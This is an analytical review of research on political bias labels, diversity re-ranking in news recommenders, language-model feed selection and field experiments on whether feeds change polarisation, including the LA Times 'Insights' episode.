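Political labels may work better when they group articles on a page. *How to Effectively Identify and Communicate Person-Targeting Media Bias* (2021) found that readers became more aware of bias when an overview grouped articles by political side. Tags added to an ordinary list had no significant effect, although a political tag on a single article did raise awareness. *Newsalyze* (Hamborg, Heinser and colleagues, 2021) also found that overviews designed to reveal bias strongly increased awareness.

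A site could use AI to reword slanted articles instead of labelling them. *Can AI Debias the News?* found that minimal changes in wording had no significant effect on conservative readers' trust. More substantial rewriting made people more receptive to news from the other side, but language models overestimated how well their own changes would work. A news site that tests its labels on simulated readers could also overestimate how well the labels work.

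### Do labels help readers choose their own side?

Most of these experiments gave people something to read and then asked them about it. On a real news site, people often see the label before they click, when they can still avoid the article.

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *To label or not to label*, tested the effects of labelling news in a controlled experiment. They drew partly on Blue Feed, Red Feed, a Wall Street Journal project that separated articles with opposing ideologies so that people could explore both. They call such markings stance labels, although the labels show a general political side as well as a position on one issue. The labels may have made people more likely to choose articles they agreed with, the opposite of the intended effect. The labels could also make fake news look more trustworthy and less extreme. Credibility labels did little to prevent either problem.

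*Mitigating Selective Exposure in Social Media Forums* (Gao, 2021) reports that the experiment used a two-column feed and that stance labels also made people agree more with fake news. When the columns in such a layout are labelled, a reader can easily skip one of them. The effect on fake news is more surprising. Perhaps a political label makes a false article look like one side's opinion, so readers consider whether they agree with it instead of whether it is true.

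Feedback about readers' own habits had a better effect. Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013), in *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*, tested a browser extension that showed people the political lean of what they had read that week and since installing it. The extension, called Balancer, classified more than 10,000 news sites and blogs and used a stick-man icon to show which way a person's reading leaned, according to PBS. People who saw the feedback moved modestly towards balance compared with a control group, by the equivalent of one or two more visits a week to sites on the other side, or five to ten more to centrist sites. People who install a program like this probably already want to read more widely, so it might do less for everyone else.

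Labels may also have little effect of any kind in ordinary browsing. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports a large field trial of NewsGuard, a browser extension that puts a green shield beside outlets it rates reliable and a red one beside those it rates unreliable. The ratings depend on practices such as correcting errors and separating news from opinion, not on political lean.

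In a trial in the summer of 2020, researchers encouraged a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard. They surveyed 3,337 people twice and had browsing records for 968 of them. After three to four weeks, NewsGuard's labels had not measurably changed the average quality of the news people read, their trust in the media or their belief in false stories. Affective polarisation had not fallen either. The trial was large enough to detect average effects of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

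More than 65% of the people with recorded browsing had not visited an unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial, so they had little to improve. Among the tenth with the least reliable news diets, the average reliability score rose by 5.4% during the trial and was 8.6% above its original level in the two weeks after the labels stopped working. This is encouraging, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

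Many participants may hardly have noticed the shields, since the typical person spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, one of the places where NewsGuard displays them. *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) likewise found in two online experiments that news labels attracted little attention and did not affect how credible a story seemed. A "left" badge might have more effect than a red shield, because people identify with a political side but not with unreliable news. Still, the NewsGuard trial is a good reason not to assume that people respond to labels at home as they do in an experiment.

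The two predictions can both be right. Highlights might make people slightly more critical of an article they have opened, while a left–right label might stop them from opening it. There is little evidence that left–right labels help people pick articles from their own side, and most of it comes from Gao and colleagues' experiment. But there is also little evidence that these labels improve people's judgement, so the case for putting them beside every headline is weak. A site should probably highlight biased wording instead if the aim is to make readers more critical. It could also try showing people a record of what they have read, to encourage them to read more widely.

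### What the Penn dashboard's users can tell us

Wang and colleagues first tested the Media Bias Detector dashboard on 13 experts in journalism, communications and political science. Each expert chose two publishers and spent ten minutes comparing their bias using any tools they could find online, then ten minutes doing the same with the dashboard. For the 11 who completed both tasks, Wang and colleagues report almost no difference in how much the two methods sharpened their awareness of bias or encouraged critical thinking. The dashboard was clearly better only at providing useful numbers for comparing publishers. Everyone used it after ten minutes of research on the same publishers, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

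The interviews were more informative. One expert noticed that the Gaza ceasefire talks had received seven articles and the Democratic National Convention 33. A label for the whole outlet could not show this difference. Several experts thought the dashboard would be useful to other people but not to themselves.

The researchers then surveyed 150 news consumers, balanced between Democrats, Republicans and independents. Participants guessed the answers to questions about news coverage, checked the dashboard and answered again. The number who thought economic news was generally negative fell from 104 to 61. The number who knew that Fox News had covered Joe Biden's age more often than the New York Times rose from 107 to 127. About a quarter of the group described the Wall Street Journal's economic coverage as neutral at the start, and 101 people did by the end.

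These results show that people could read the charts and remember what they had seen for a few minutes, but not that they became better judges of news. In the Wall Street Journal question, the "correct" answer came from GPT-4o's labels. Participants' general views of media bias did not change significantly, although 109 thought that using the dashboard over time would definitely or possibly change their views.

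The survey is more useful as a guide to design. Almost half the participants (71) thought the dashboard could be simpler for the average user. Learning that AI had produced the labels did not change their trust on average, but learning that humans checked the labels increased it.

Neither study can show whether the dashboard affects polarisation. The researchers did not measure people's feelings about the other party, their opinions on policy or what they read afterwards, and the survey had no control group. To test this properly, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use the dashboard or not for several months, track their reading and ask them to rate both parties on a feeling thermometer before and after.

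### "Insights" at the Los Angeles Times

On 3 March 2025 Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of the Los Angeles Times, introduced an AI tool called Insights for "Voices", the paper's category for opinion, commentary and editorials. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the tool estimated where an article's views fell on the political spectrum, summarised the article and added different views from other sources. The Decoder reported that Soon-Shiong celebrated it as a victory against information bubbles.

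The trouble began with a column Gustavo Arellano published on 25 February. According to the Daily Beast, Anaheim's city council had failed to mark the hundredth anniversary of the removal of four members linked to the Ku Klux Klan. Arellano called the Klan's presence a "stain" on Anaheim's history and argued that the city's leaders should learn from it.

Insights added a note saying that local historical accounts of the 1920s Klan occasionally presented it as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". Ryan Mac, a New York Times journalist, pointed out the note in a Bluesky post. The LA Times removed Insights from the column one day after the tool's launch, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*.

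Arellano thought the AI had got the history right, because people in Orange County had long played down the Klan. In a follow-up on 7 March, he pointed out that news reports had quoted only part of the note. The paper's managing editor, Hector Becerra, later told staff that the note had not defended the Klan, but that its passive and almost backwards phrasing had led people to misread it.

They have a point that the sentence can be read as a criticism of those accounts. But Insights offered it as one of the "different views" on a column condemning the Klan, where readers could easily take it for the other side of the argument. This is automated false balance. A tool designed to supply opposing views will eventually be used on a subject that has no respectable opposing view.

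*The LA Times' new AI tool sympathized with the KKK* reports that Insights gave a centrist rating to an article by Scott Jennings that made right-leaning arguments about President Trump's response to the Los Angeles wildfires. Centre collapse produces this kind of mistake, but one example isn't enough to tell whether the tool suffered from it.

Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, argues that even accurate ratings make opinion pieces less persuasive by making it harder for readers to change their minds. For example, a liberal reader might be warming to a column about school choice until a "right" label reminds her that agreeing would mean siding with conservatives. Nobody seems to have tested this on Insights, but labels could plausibly harden opinions this way, even among people who read the other side.

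Soon-Shiong had also wanted a "bias meter" like the one on AllSides, but the paper never launched it. "Thank God there is no real bias meter," Becerra told staff on 4 April 2025, according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. Despite the controversy, the paper was still using Insights on opinion pieces that month, though not on news stories.

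## Using political labels to rank and recommend news

A recommender can use political labels to decide which headlines a reader sees and in what order. Someone then has to decide how much of each side the feed should contain.

### How a recommender scores items

Most recommenders learn from behaviour such as clicks and ratings, as Zhao (2025), in *From Enhancement to Exploitation*, explains, and use it to predict what each person will want next. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. According to the description that accompanies the code, X (2026), the system first collects posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere on the site. It removes duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A model then predicts how likely the user is to like each remaining post, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. The score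 is

score = sum of (weight × probability) over all these actions

Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. X published its working weights in August 2026, and copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking it (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). If these were the only two actions and a like had a weight of 1, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link would score 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. A post with a 4% chance of a like and a 0.4% chance of a copied link would score 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 and rank higher, although the user is less likely to like it. These weights may be out of date. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk, who owns X, announced changes in October that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies.

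X's model scores each post separately, so that the score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch. The score therefore can't reflect how varied the whole list is. If someone mostly clicks on right-leaning articles, a high score may be accurate for each one, but the feed will still be one-sided.

Fixing this requires a re-ranking step. X already uses one to lower the scores of posts by an author who appears repeatedly. A news app could similarly lower the scores of articles when the same political lean appears repeatedly.

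### Adding political variety one place at a time

Suppose an app has scored six articles for a reader who usually clicks on right-leaning news, and has room for three.

| Article | Relevance | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Right |
| B | 0.85 | Right |
| C | 0.80 | Right |
| D | 0.70 | Centre |
| E | 0.60 | Left |
| F | 0.55 | Left |

The app fills the places one at a time. For each place it picks the article with the highest value of

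(1 − λ) × relevance + λ × novelty

An article's novelty is 1 if its political lean is not yet in the list and 0 if it is. The parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much weight variety gets.

With λ = 0.1, A ranks first because every lean is new and A is the most relevant. B ranks second with 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, ahead of D with 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 = 0.73. D then ranks third, narrowly ahead of C at 0.72. With λ = 0.3, D ranks second at 0.79 and E ranks third at 0.72, both ahead of B at 0.595.

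| λ | Articles chosen | Total relevance | Relevance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | 2.55 | none |
| 0.1 | A, B, D | 2.45 | 4% |
| 0.3 | A, D, E | 2.20 | 14% |

Under this rule, adding a new political lean counts as much as λ ÷ (1 − λ) points of relevance. When λ is 0.1, that is 0.11 points, which is enough to rank D above C but not above B. In this example, every λ between 0.2 and 1 gives the same three articles.

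The 14% is a loss of predicted relevance. The actual loss could be larger or smaller, because the app has rarely shown this reader left-leaning articles and so has little evidence of how much she would like E.

The rule also has no effect once each lean has appeared. In a feed of 20 articles, the other 17 places would go to the most relevant articles, which could all lean right. The rule also depends on correct labels. If the classifier mislabelled C as centre, the app would choose A, C and E, and two of the three would lean right.

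To control the political mix of the whole feed, the app can replace the novelty score with the difference between each political lean's target share and its share of the feed so far. If the target is one-third left-leaning articles and only one of the first ten leans left, left-leaning articles get a bonus of 0.33 − 0.10 = 0.23 instead of a novelty score of 1 or 0. This method requires the developers to choose the targets.

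### Which mix should a feed aim for?

Take an invented country where 30% of published articles lean left, 50% are centre and 20% lean right. In surveys, 30% of its people place themselves on the left, 30% in the centre and 40% on the right. A feed with 30 places could aim for any of these mixes:

| Target | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mix of published articles | 9 | 15 | 6 |
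| Mix of public opinion | 9 | 9 | 12 |

Right-leaning articles get either six or twelve places depending on the target, even though the articles and their labels are the same. A better classifier would make either target easier to meet but wouldn't determine which one is fair.

Equal shares are simple to explain, but they depend on how many categories there are. If the app used five (left, lean left, centre, lean right and right), the centre would get six places instead of ten. Matching what publishers print avoids this problem but gives the most space to whoever publishes the most, so a media group could gain places by running the same story on ten websites. Matching public opinion prevents that, but it nearly removes small political movements from the feed. It also assumes that people want the mix of articles to match the mix of views among the public. None of these targets depends on whether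 the articles are true, so all three could give space to the false vaccine claim in the earlier example.

### What theories of democracy ask of a recommender

In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) argues that there is no gold standard for a democratic recommender, because theories of democracy differ on what citizens need the news for.

In liberal theories, a citizen's main political task is to vote, and between elections people may read what they like. A feed of A, B and C is acceptable if the reader chose it freely, can change the settings and can find the main election issues somewhere. Popular ideas may get more prominence than unpopular ones. An app based on these theories would let the reader set λ. Helberger sees a use for filter bubbles under these theories, since they could help people with specialist interests become more expert.

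Participatory theories expect citizens to take an active part in politics, which requires them to know about all the significant interests in society. Editors would set λ, and the app would nudge a reader who stays on one side to try something else. The mix editors should aim for is less clear, because Helberger associates the participatory model with equality instead of proportionality in her text but lists proportional representation of the main viewpoints in her summary table.

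Deliberative theories hold that people form their opinions by weighing them against other people's. Helberger says these theories require equal representation, and that a recommender should offer views the reader hasn't encountered. The right-leaning reader would get more articles like E, and a left-leaning reader would get more like A. To do this, the app has to work out each reader's politics, which is uncomfortable because Helberger also argues that people need some privacy in their reading to develop new ideas.

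Critical theories favour marginalised voices. Left and right labels do little to identify these voices, because an article quoting migrant farm workers and a column by a famous senator could both be labelled left. An app would need to record who speaks in each article.

The theories also disagree about tone. Helberger thinks a participatory recommender could favour emotional or even activist articles, but a deliberative one should prefer calm and impartial writing. An app that demoted heated language would therefore favour the deliberative theory. Helberger considers the deliberative version realistic for public broadcasters but unlikely on social media. Clicks are a poor measure of success for any service that aims to do more than please its users. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) instead examines how to assess the diversity of recommendations.

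### When a language model chooses the posts

Some new services use a language model to select content. For example, the social network Bluesky has launched Attie, which uses Anthropic's Claude to build a feed from a user's description. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) tested what such models choose when the prompt doesn't mention politics. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash sets of 100 posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked each model to pick ten from each set. The models received up to 200 characters of each post and no information about its author or popularity.

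The researchers used six prompts. One was just "Rank these posts." In the other five, they asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, get the most engagement, inform people or start a debate. They ran 100 rounds for each combination of model, platform and prompt, and the models chose 54,000 of the 540,000 posts they were shown.

The chosen posts scored higher than the rest on a polarisation scale from 0 to 1. The average difference was 0.231 with the debate prompt, 0.208 with the plain prompt, 0.157 with the engagement prompt and 0.149 with the informative prompt. Pagan and colleagues conclude that models favour polarising content by default and that a prompt without a stated goal can't be treated as unbiased.

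They are right about the plain prompt, but the polarisation scale may mostly measure whether a post is about news. The same program produced the polarisation scores and sorted the posts by topic, and the two sets of results are almost identical:

| Posts | Average polarisation score | Share about news and social concerns |
|---|---|---|
| All Twitter/X posts | 0.45 | 44.6% |
| All Bluesky posts | 0.80 | 77.5% |
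| All Reddit posts | 0.82 | 82.3% |
| Change on Twitter/X with the debate prompt | +0.41 | +41.8 points |

The models may therefore simply have favoured news over posts about daily life. The effect could be much smaller in a news app, where every item is news.

All three models also favoured left-leaning authors on Twitter/X, the only platform where the researchers could estimate authors' politics. Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9% of the posts on offer and about 27% of those chosen. Right-leaning authors' share fell from 43.4% to about 39%, and Claude disfavoured them the most. Pagan and colleagues say the recommendations inverted the platform's political composition, but on these averages right-leaning authors still wrote more of the chosen posts than left-leaning authors did.

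The models couldn't see who had written a post, so they must have responded to its content. Left-leaning authors may have written more about news, for example. The posts also came from only 279 authors, so a few prolific ones could have affected the result. Two small language models had guessed the authors' politics from their profiles and posts.

The prompt strongly affected which posts the models chose. The share of left-leaning authors rose by 16.7 percentage points with the debate prompt and 14.4 with the plain one, but did not rise with the viral prompt. The viral prompt also left the average polarisation score almost unchanged. However, it reduced the share of news on Twitter/X by 9 points, which makes it a poor solution for a news service. Only the engagement prompt didn't under-represent right-leaning authors, but it made the models choose more toxic posts. The informative prompt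 reduced toxicity and cut the share of right-leaning authors by 12.4 points.

Pagan and colleagues conclude that prompts alone can't make the selection fair to different groups of authors. But they didn't test a prompt that asked for political balance, which might work better than the six they tried. A developer could also have the model score the posts and then apply a re-ranking rule, which would enforce the intended mix even if the model didn't follow its instructions.

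### How Twitter and X have used political data

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published part of its recommendation code, and readers found that it recorded whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican, a "power user" or Elon Musk. According to Capelouto (2023), in *Elon Musk’s tweets get their own category in Twitter’s algorithm*, Twitter's engineers said these labels only tracked how posts from different groups performed. Executives added that the party labels were old and had helped the company check whether its feed promoted some groups more than others. Musk said the labels shouldn't be there and ordered their removal.

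In January 2026 Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, said the earlier code contained measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. But the engineers' explanation fits the evidence better, because the edit that deleted the labels described them as code for measuring how often users were served posts from specific groups (quoted in Messing, 2023, *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*).

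Measurements can still change a feed if a company uses them to decide which features to launch. Messing points out that conservative accounts tend to share more misinformation, so a feature that reduces misinformation may affect them more. Suppose a new filter demotes 90% of false posts and no true ones. If 6% of posts from Republican accounts and 2% of posts from Democratic accounts are false, the filter will demote 5.4% of Republican posts and 1.8% of Democratic posts, a gap of 3.6 points. A rule against launching any feature with a partisan gap of more than two points would block this filter, even though the filter treats all false posts the same way.

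Without any check, however, engineers could launch a filter that really was biased and never notice. A better test would compare how often the filter wrongly demotes *accurate* posts from each side. In the invented example both figures are zero, so the filter would pass. This test requires political labels and also people to judge accuracy, so it is slower and more expensive.

X's 2026 description of its feed mentions no political labels. X says it has removed every hand-designed feature, so that the model learns what is relevant from each user's past behaviour. This doesn't prove that the feed uses no political data. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, the developer Aras examined the published code and found a step that guesses some users' gender and a place for other demographic information. Parts of the code were missing, so Aras couldn't tell how the live system used either.

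A recommender can favour one political side without using political labels, because it can learn which posts get a reaction. Wiedemann's expert opinion is that this helps populist and right-wing accounts, whose angry posts attract more replies. There is also some direct evidence from a study in Nature, which found that X's algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia (2026). Deleting party labels does not prevent this kind of slant and may make it harder for the company's engineers to detect.

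The audit by Pagan and colleagues provides little evidence about X's feed, even though X calls its ranking model "Grok-based". X's model predicts engagement from a user's history, whereas the audited models chose posts from a list without tailoring their choices to a user. Attie is more similar to the audited models, but it follows a user's request, which the audit's prompts didn't include.

### Why neutral rewriting doesn't balance a feed

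A publisher might hope to avoid choosing a political mix by having a language model rewrite every article in neutral language. Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) studied the effects of AI rewriting in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*. They had GPT-4o edit 11 news articles, including some about human rights, and write new ones on the same topics. Six people rated all the versions from −3 to +3 for racial, gender and political bias, tone and how factual they seemed, without knowing which ones AI had produced.

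On the racial scale, a hostile article scored below zero, while one that quoted the people affected could score as high as +3. GPT-4o generally moved articles towards the middle. It made hostile articles less hostile, but it also lowered the scores of supportive ones, by 0.125 points when it edited them and by 0.417 when it wrote new versions. Kaeberlein and Alikhani interpret the lower scores as a sign that the model had removed relevant voices.

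This worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. They didn't count the quotations, and none of the changes on the racial scale was statistically significant. The clearest change was that left-leaning articles moved 0.7 points towards the political centre after editing. Edited articles also seemed slightly more factual on average, but editing adds no evidence to a story, so smoothing the wording of a false claim could make it more convincing.

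Neutral rewriting could remove a person's account from a story. In an invented example, a report on evictions quotes a tenant who says her landlord cut off the heating in January. A neutral rewrite replaces the quote with a statement that tenants and landlords disagree about conditions in the building. The new version contains no loaded words, and a classifier would probably label it centre, but readers no longer learn what the tenant says happened.

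Removing slanted wording from articles does not change which articles the app selects, even if the rewrite keeps every fact and quotation. If the app chose articles A, B and C, the reader would still get three stories that right-leaning outlets or writers thought worth telling, with the facts they thought worth including. She would see what E reported only if the app also put E in the list.

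## Whether changing the political mix of a feed changes polarisation

A recommender can change how much people see of each political side without changing their opinions or feelings. Researchers have tested for such changes by altering the feeds of randomly chosen Americans and surveying them afterwards. Most of the effects were small, and several experiments found none. The best evidence that a feed can reduce dislike of the other party comes from moving hostile posts down, which requires labelling posts for hostility rather than as left, centre or right.

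### Paying people to follow the other side

Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week in October 2017 for *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018). They used each person's views on ten policy statements to place them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

A week later the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated Twitter account for a month, without telling them what it would post. Democrats got a conservative account and Republicans a liberal one. Each account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and non-profit groups. The researchers inferred the politics of these sources from who followed whom, assuming that people tend to follow accounts they agree with. Participants could earn up to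 another $18 from weekly surveys that checked whether they were reading the tweets.

Republicans who got the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than Republicans who didn't. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.21. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which could easily be chance. Messages from the other side thus seem to have caused a backlash among Republicans, pushing them further away from it.

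The shifts for the two parties differ by 0.10 points, with a margin of error of about 0.10, so Democrats may have reacted much as Republicans did.

Bail and colleagues also give a much larger figure, 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who answered every question about the messages correctly. The safest estimate is still 0.12, the shift across all the Republicans who received the offer. The increase from 0.12 to 0.60 is mostly arithmetic, so it does not show that closer reading caused a stronger backlash. The method assumes that the offer changed nobody who failed to comply, and therefore attributes the whole group's shift to those who did. About 57% of the Republicans followed the account, and 0.12 ÷ 0.57 is 0.21. Only 17% answered every question correctly, and 0.12 ÷ 0.17 is 0.71. The published figures, 0.19 and 0.60, are close to these.

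The cause is also unclear. Bail and colleagues can't rule out that Republicans were reacting to more political messages of any kind, or to the women and ethnic minorities whose messages the liberal account retweeted. The scale measures policy views, so the result is about ideological polarisation and doesn't show whether these Republicans came to dislike Democrats more.

### Offering people the other side's news

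*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) used a gentler method, inviting people to subscribe to news outlets without paying them to do so. Levy recruited Facebook users through advertisements in February and March 2018, and 37,494 completed the first survey. At the end of the survey, a random third saw buttons for subscribing to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and the New York Times. Another third saw buttons for conservative outlets, such as Fox News and the Wall Street Journal, and the rest saw none. About half of those offered outlets subscribed to at least one. Levy measured each outlet's slant by the politics of the Facebook users who shared its articles.

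About two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey. Levy combined five questions, including the feeling thermometer and how upset people would be if their child married someone from the other party, into an index of affective polarisation. The index was 0.03 standard deviations lower among people who had been offered opposing outlets than among people offered outlets on their own side. For those who subscribed, he estimates the difference at 0.06. On the thermometer, the gap between the two parties narrowed by 0.58 degrees, or 0.96 for subscribers, though this result was significant only at the looser 10% level.

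Opinions on policies and politicians hardly changed. The estimated effect was 0.005 standard deviations, and the confidence interval excludes effects larger than 0.8% of the difference between liberals and conservatives.

It is harder to say whether opposing news reduced hostility or friendly news increased it. Levy's comparison with the group that got no offer suggests that opposing news reduced hostility more than friendly news increased it. But 49% of that group answered the second survey, compared with 46% of those who got an offer. When he allowed for the most unfavourable pattern of dropouts, the results were compatible with no effect.

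The offers changed what people read. Among 1,835 participants who let a browser extension record their reading, an offer of opposing outlets raised visits to those outlets' websites by 79% over two weeks, from an average of 1.70 visits to about 3. However, Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from their new subscriptions when the outlets were on the opposing side.

### Cutting like-minded content on Facebook

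In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report an experiment on 23,377 American adults, run with the help of Facebook's owner, Meta. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. For half the participants, Facebook moved all content from friends, pages and groups on their own political side lower in the feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election.

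A Facebook classifier scored every user from 0 (left) to 1 (right). A page's score was the average for the people who followed it or shared its content. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal and sources at 0.6 or above as conservative. The intervention had a large effect on the feed:

| Source of the content | Unaltered feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's own side | 53.7% | 36.2% |
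| Neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |

More than half of the freed space in the feed went to sources on neither side. Most people follow few accounts they disagree with, so a platform that only reorders existing content soon runs out of opposing posts to show.

Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes they had chosen in advance, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. But they report that their sample could detect a change of about 0.02 in affective polarisation, so an effect like Levy's 0.03 would probably have shown up.

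In Levy's experiment, participants saw news from outlets they had agreed to follow, whereas the Facebook experiment mostly replaced content from some friends, groups and pages with content from others.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Their four experiments had 8,883 participants. In three of the experiments, each person started with one video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. These came either from a slanted system, which offered three videos from the same side as the previous video and one from the other side, or from a balanced system, which offered two from each side.

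In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for 23 minutes on average. The slanted system changed which videos they chose and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their policy views, their trust in the media or their feelings about the other party. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, that recommendations radicalise people by becoming steadily more extreme. It assigned people to a sequence of videos that were either equally extreme or increasingly extreme, and again found no substantial difference.

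These results are evidence against a single session radicalising ordinary viewers, but weaker evidence against a small, lasting influence. The two systems differed by only one recommendation in four, and Liu, Baum and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), that academic experiments can't feasibly detect very small effects. Liu and colleagues also describe a longer trial on real YouTube accounts, in which Haroon and others nudged more than 2,000 frequent users towards balanced news. The users watched more of it, but their attitudes did not detectably change.

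### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Experiments can also compare a platform's algorithm with a feed that shows the newest posts first. Researchers working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithm to such a feed during the 2020 election and found no effect on polarisation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that this result depended on the direction of the switch.

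In the summer of 2023, researchers paid American users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study switching the algorithm off for the first group and on for the second. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these views. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or on which party people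 identified with.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the algorithm introduces people to accounts they then follow. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account from the researchers' list, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Someone who returns to the chronological feed still sees posts from these accounts. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off could therefore show no effect even if the algorithm had already changed people's views. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could also arise because people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed differ from everyone else in ways the survey missed.

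This test did not isolate the effect of political lean. Posts that a language program labelled conservative made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, against 14.6% of the chronological one. But the algorithm also cut posts from news outlets by more than half and showed more posts from entertainment accounts and activists, and any of these changes could have contributed to the result.

Gauthier and colleagues say the algorithm did not affect polarisation, by which they mean affective polarisation. It may still have affected ideological polarisation. Their results suggest that Republicans and independents moved to the right while Democrats stayed where they were. If so, the two parties' supporters ended up further apart on the issues, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

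### Pushing hostile posts down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ranked posts by hostility without changing the balance between left and right. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. Participants joined the ten-day experiment between July and August 2024, and 1,256 finished it. The researchers measured participants' normal feeds for the first three days. For the next seven, a browser extension reordered the posts before they appeared.

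A language model identified political posts and checked each one for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and a biased reading of disputed facts. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up about a third of the political posts people saw and 10.6% of everything in their feeds.

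In one experiment with 727 people, the extension moved all hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants. This half saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group. A day after the experiment ended, they felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree thermometer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Those participants became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

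Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. But the effects were in opposite directions in the two experiments, as expected if hostility matters, which gives the findings some support. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results, with a warming of 3.24 degrees and a cooling of 2.56. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when the extension removed hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

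Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2.11 degrees to about three years of growth in American affective polarisation. Such comparisons depend heavily on which estimate of that growth is used. Levy found that the thermometer gap grew by 3.83 or 10.52 degrees between 1996 and 2016, depending on whether he included people who answered the 2016 survey online.

Piccardi and colleagues found that showing people fewer hostile posts on X did not significantly change their time on the platform, likes or reposts. This is relevant to platforms that might fear a calmer feed would lose users. Like and repost rates were slightly lower, however, and a bigger experiment might confirm a small drop.

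*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extends this approach to Facebook, X and Reddit. The study compared five alternative ranking algorithms with an unaltered feed, using a browser extension that could add posts as well as move them. Between July and September 2024, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. According to the paper's subtitle, the result was less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement".

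Even an experiment this large can't compare individual algorithms very precisely. Each algorithm was assigned to a seventh of the participants, or about 1,340 of those who stayed in the study, and the control group was twice as large. If everyone answered the final survey, the margin of error for one algorithm's effect would be about 0.07 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's earlier answers. The experiment could easily miss an effect as small as Levy's.

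### Has anyone found the backlash again?

No later experiment repeated Bail and colleagues' design, so none can overturn their result. But the experiments that came closest found no backlash. Levy found no evidence that offers of opposing news had pushed liberals or conservatives further towards their own side. Nyhan and colleagues increased exposure to the other side and estimated 272 effects for subgroups, including people with different ideologies. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

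Levy gives two plausible reasons for the difference. First, the accounts in Bail and colleagues' Twitter experiment retweeted many politicians and opinion leaders, who may annoy opponents more than a news outlet does. Second, Bail and colleagues paid people to keep reading. A conservative who strongly disliked MSNBC could decline Levy's offer, but a similar person in the Twitter experiment had a financial reason to put up with the messages, and this pressure may provoke people who would normally avoid such content.

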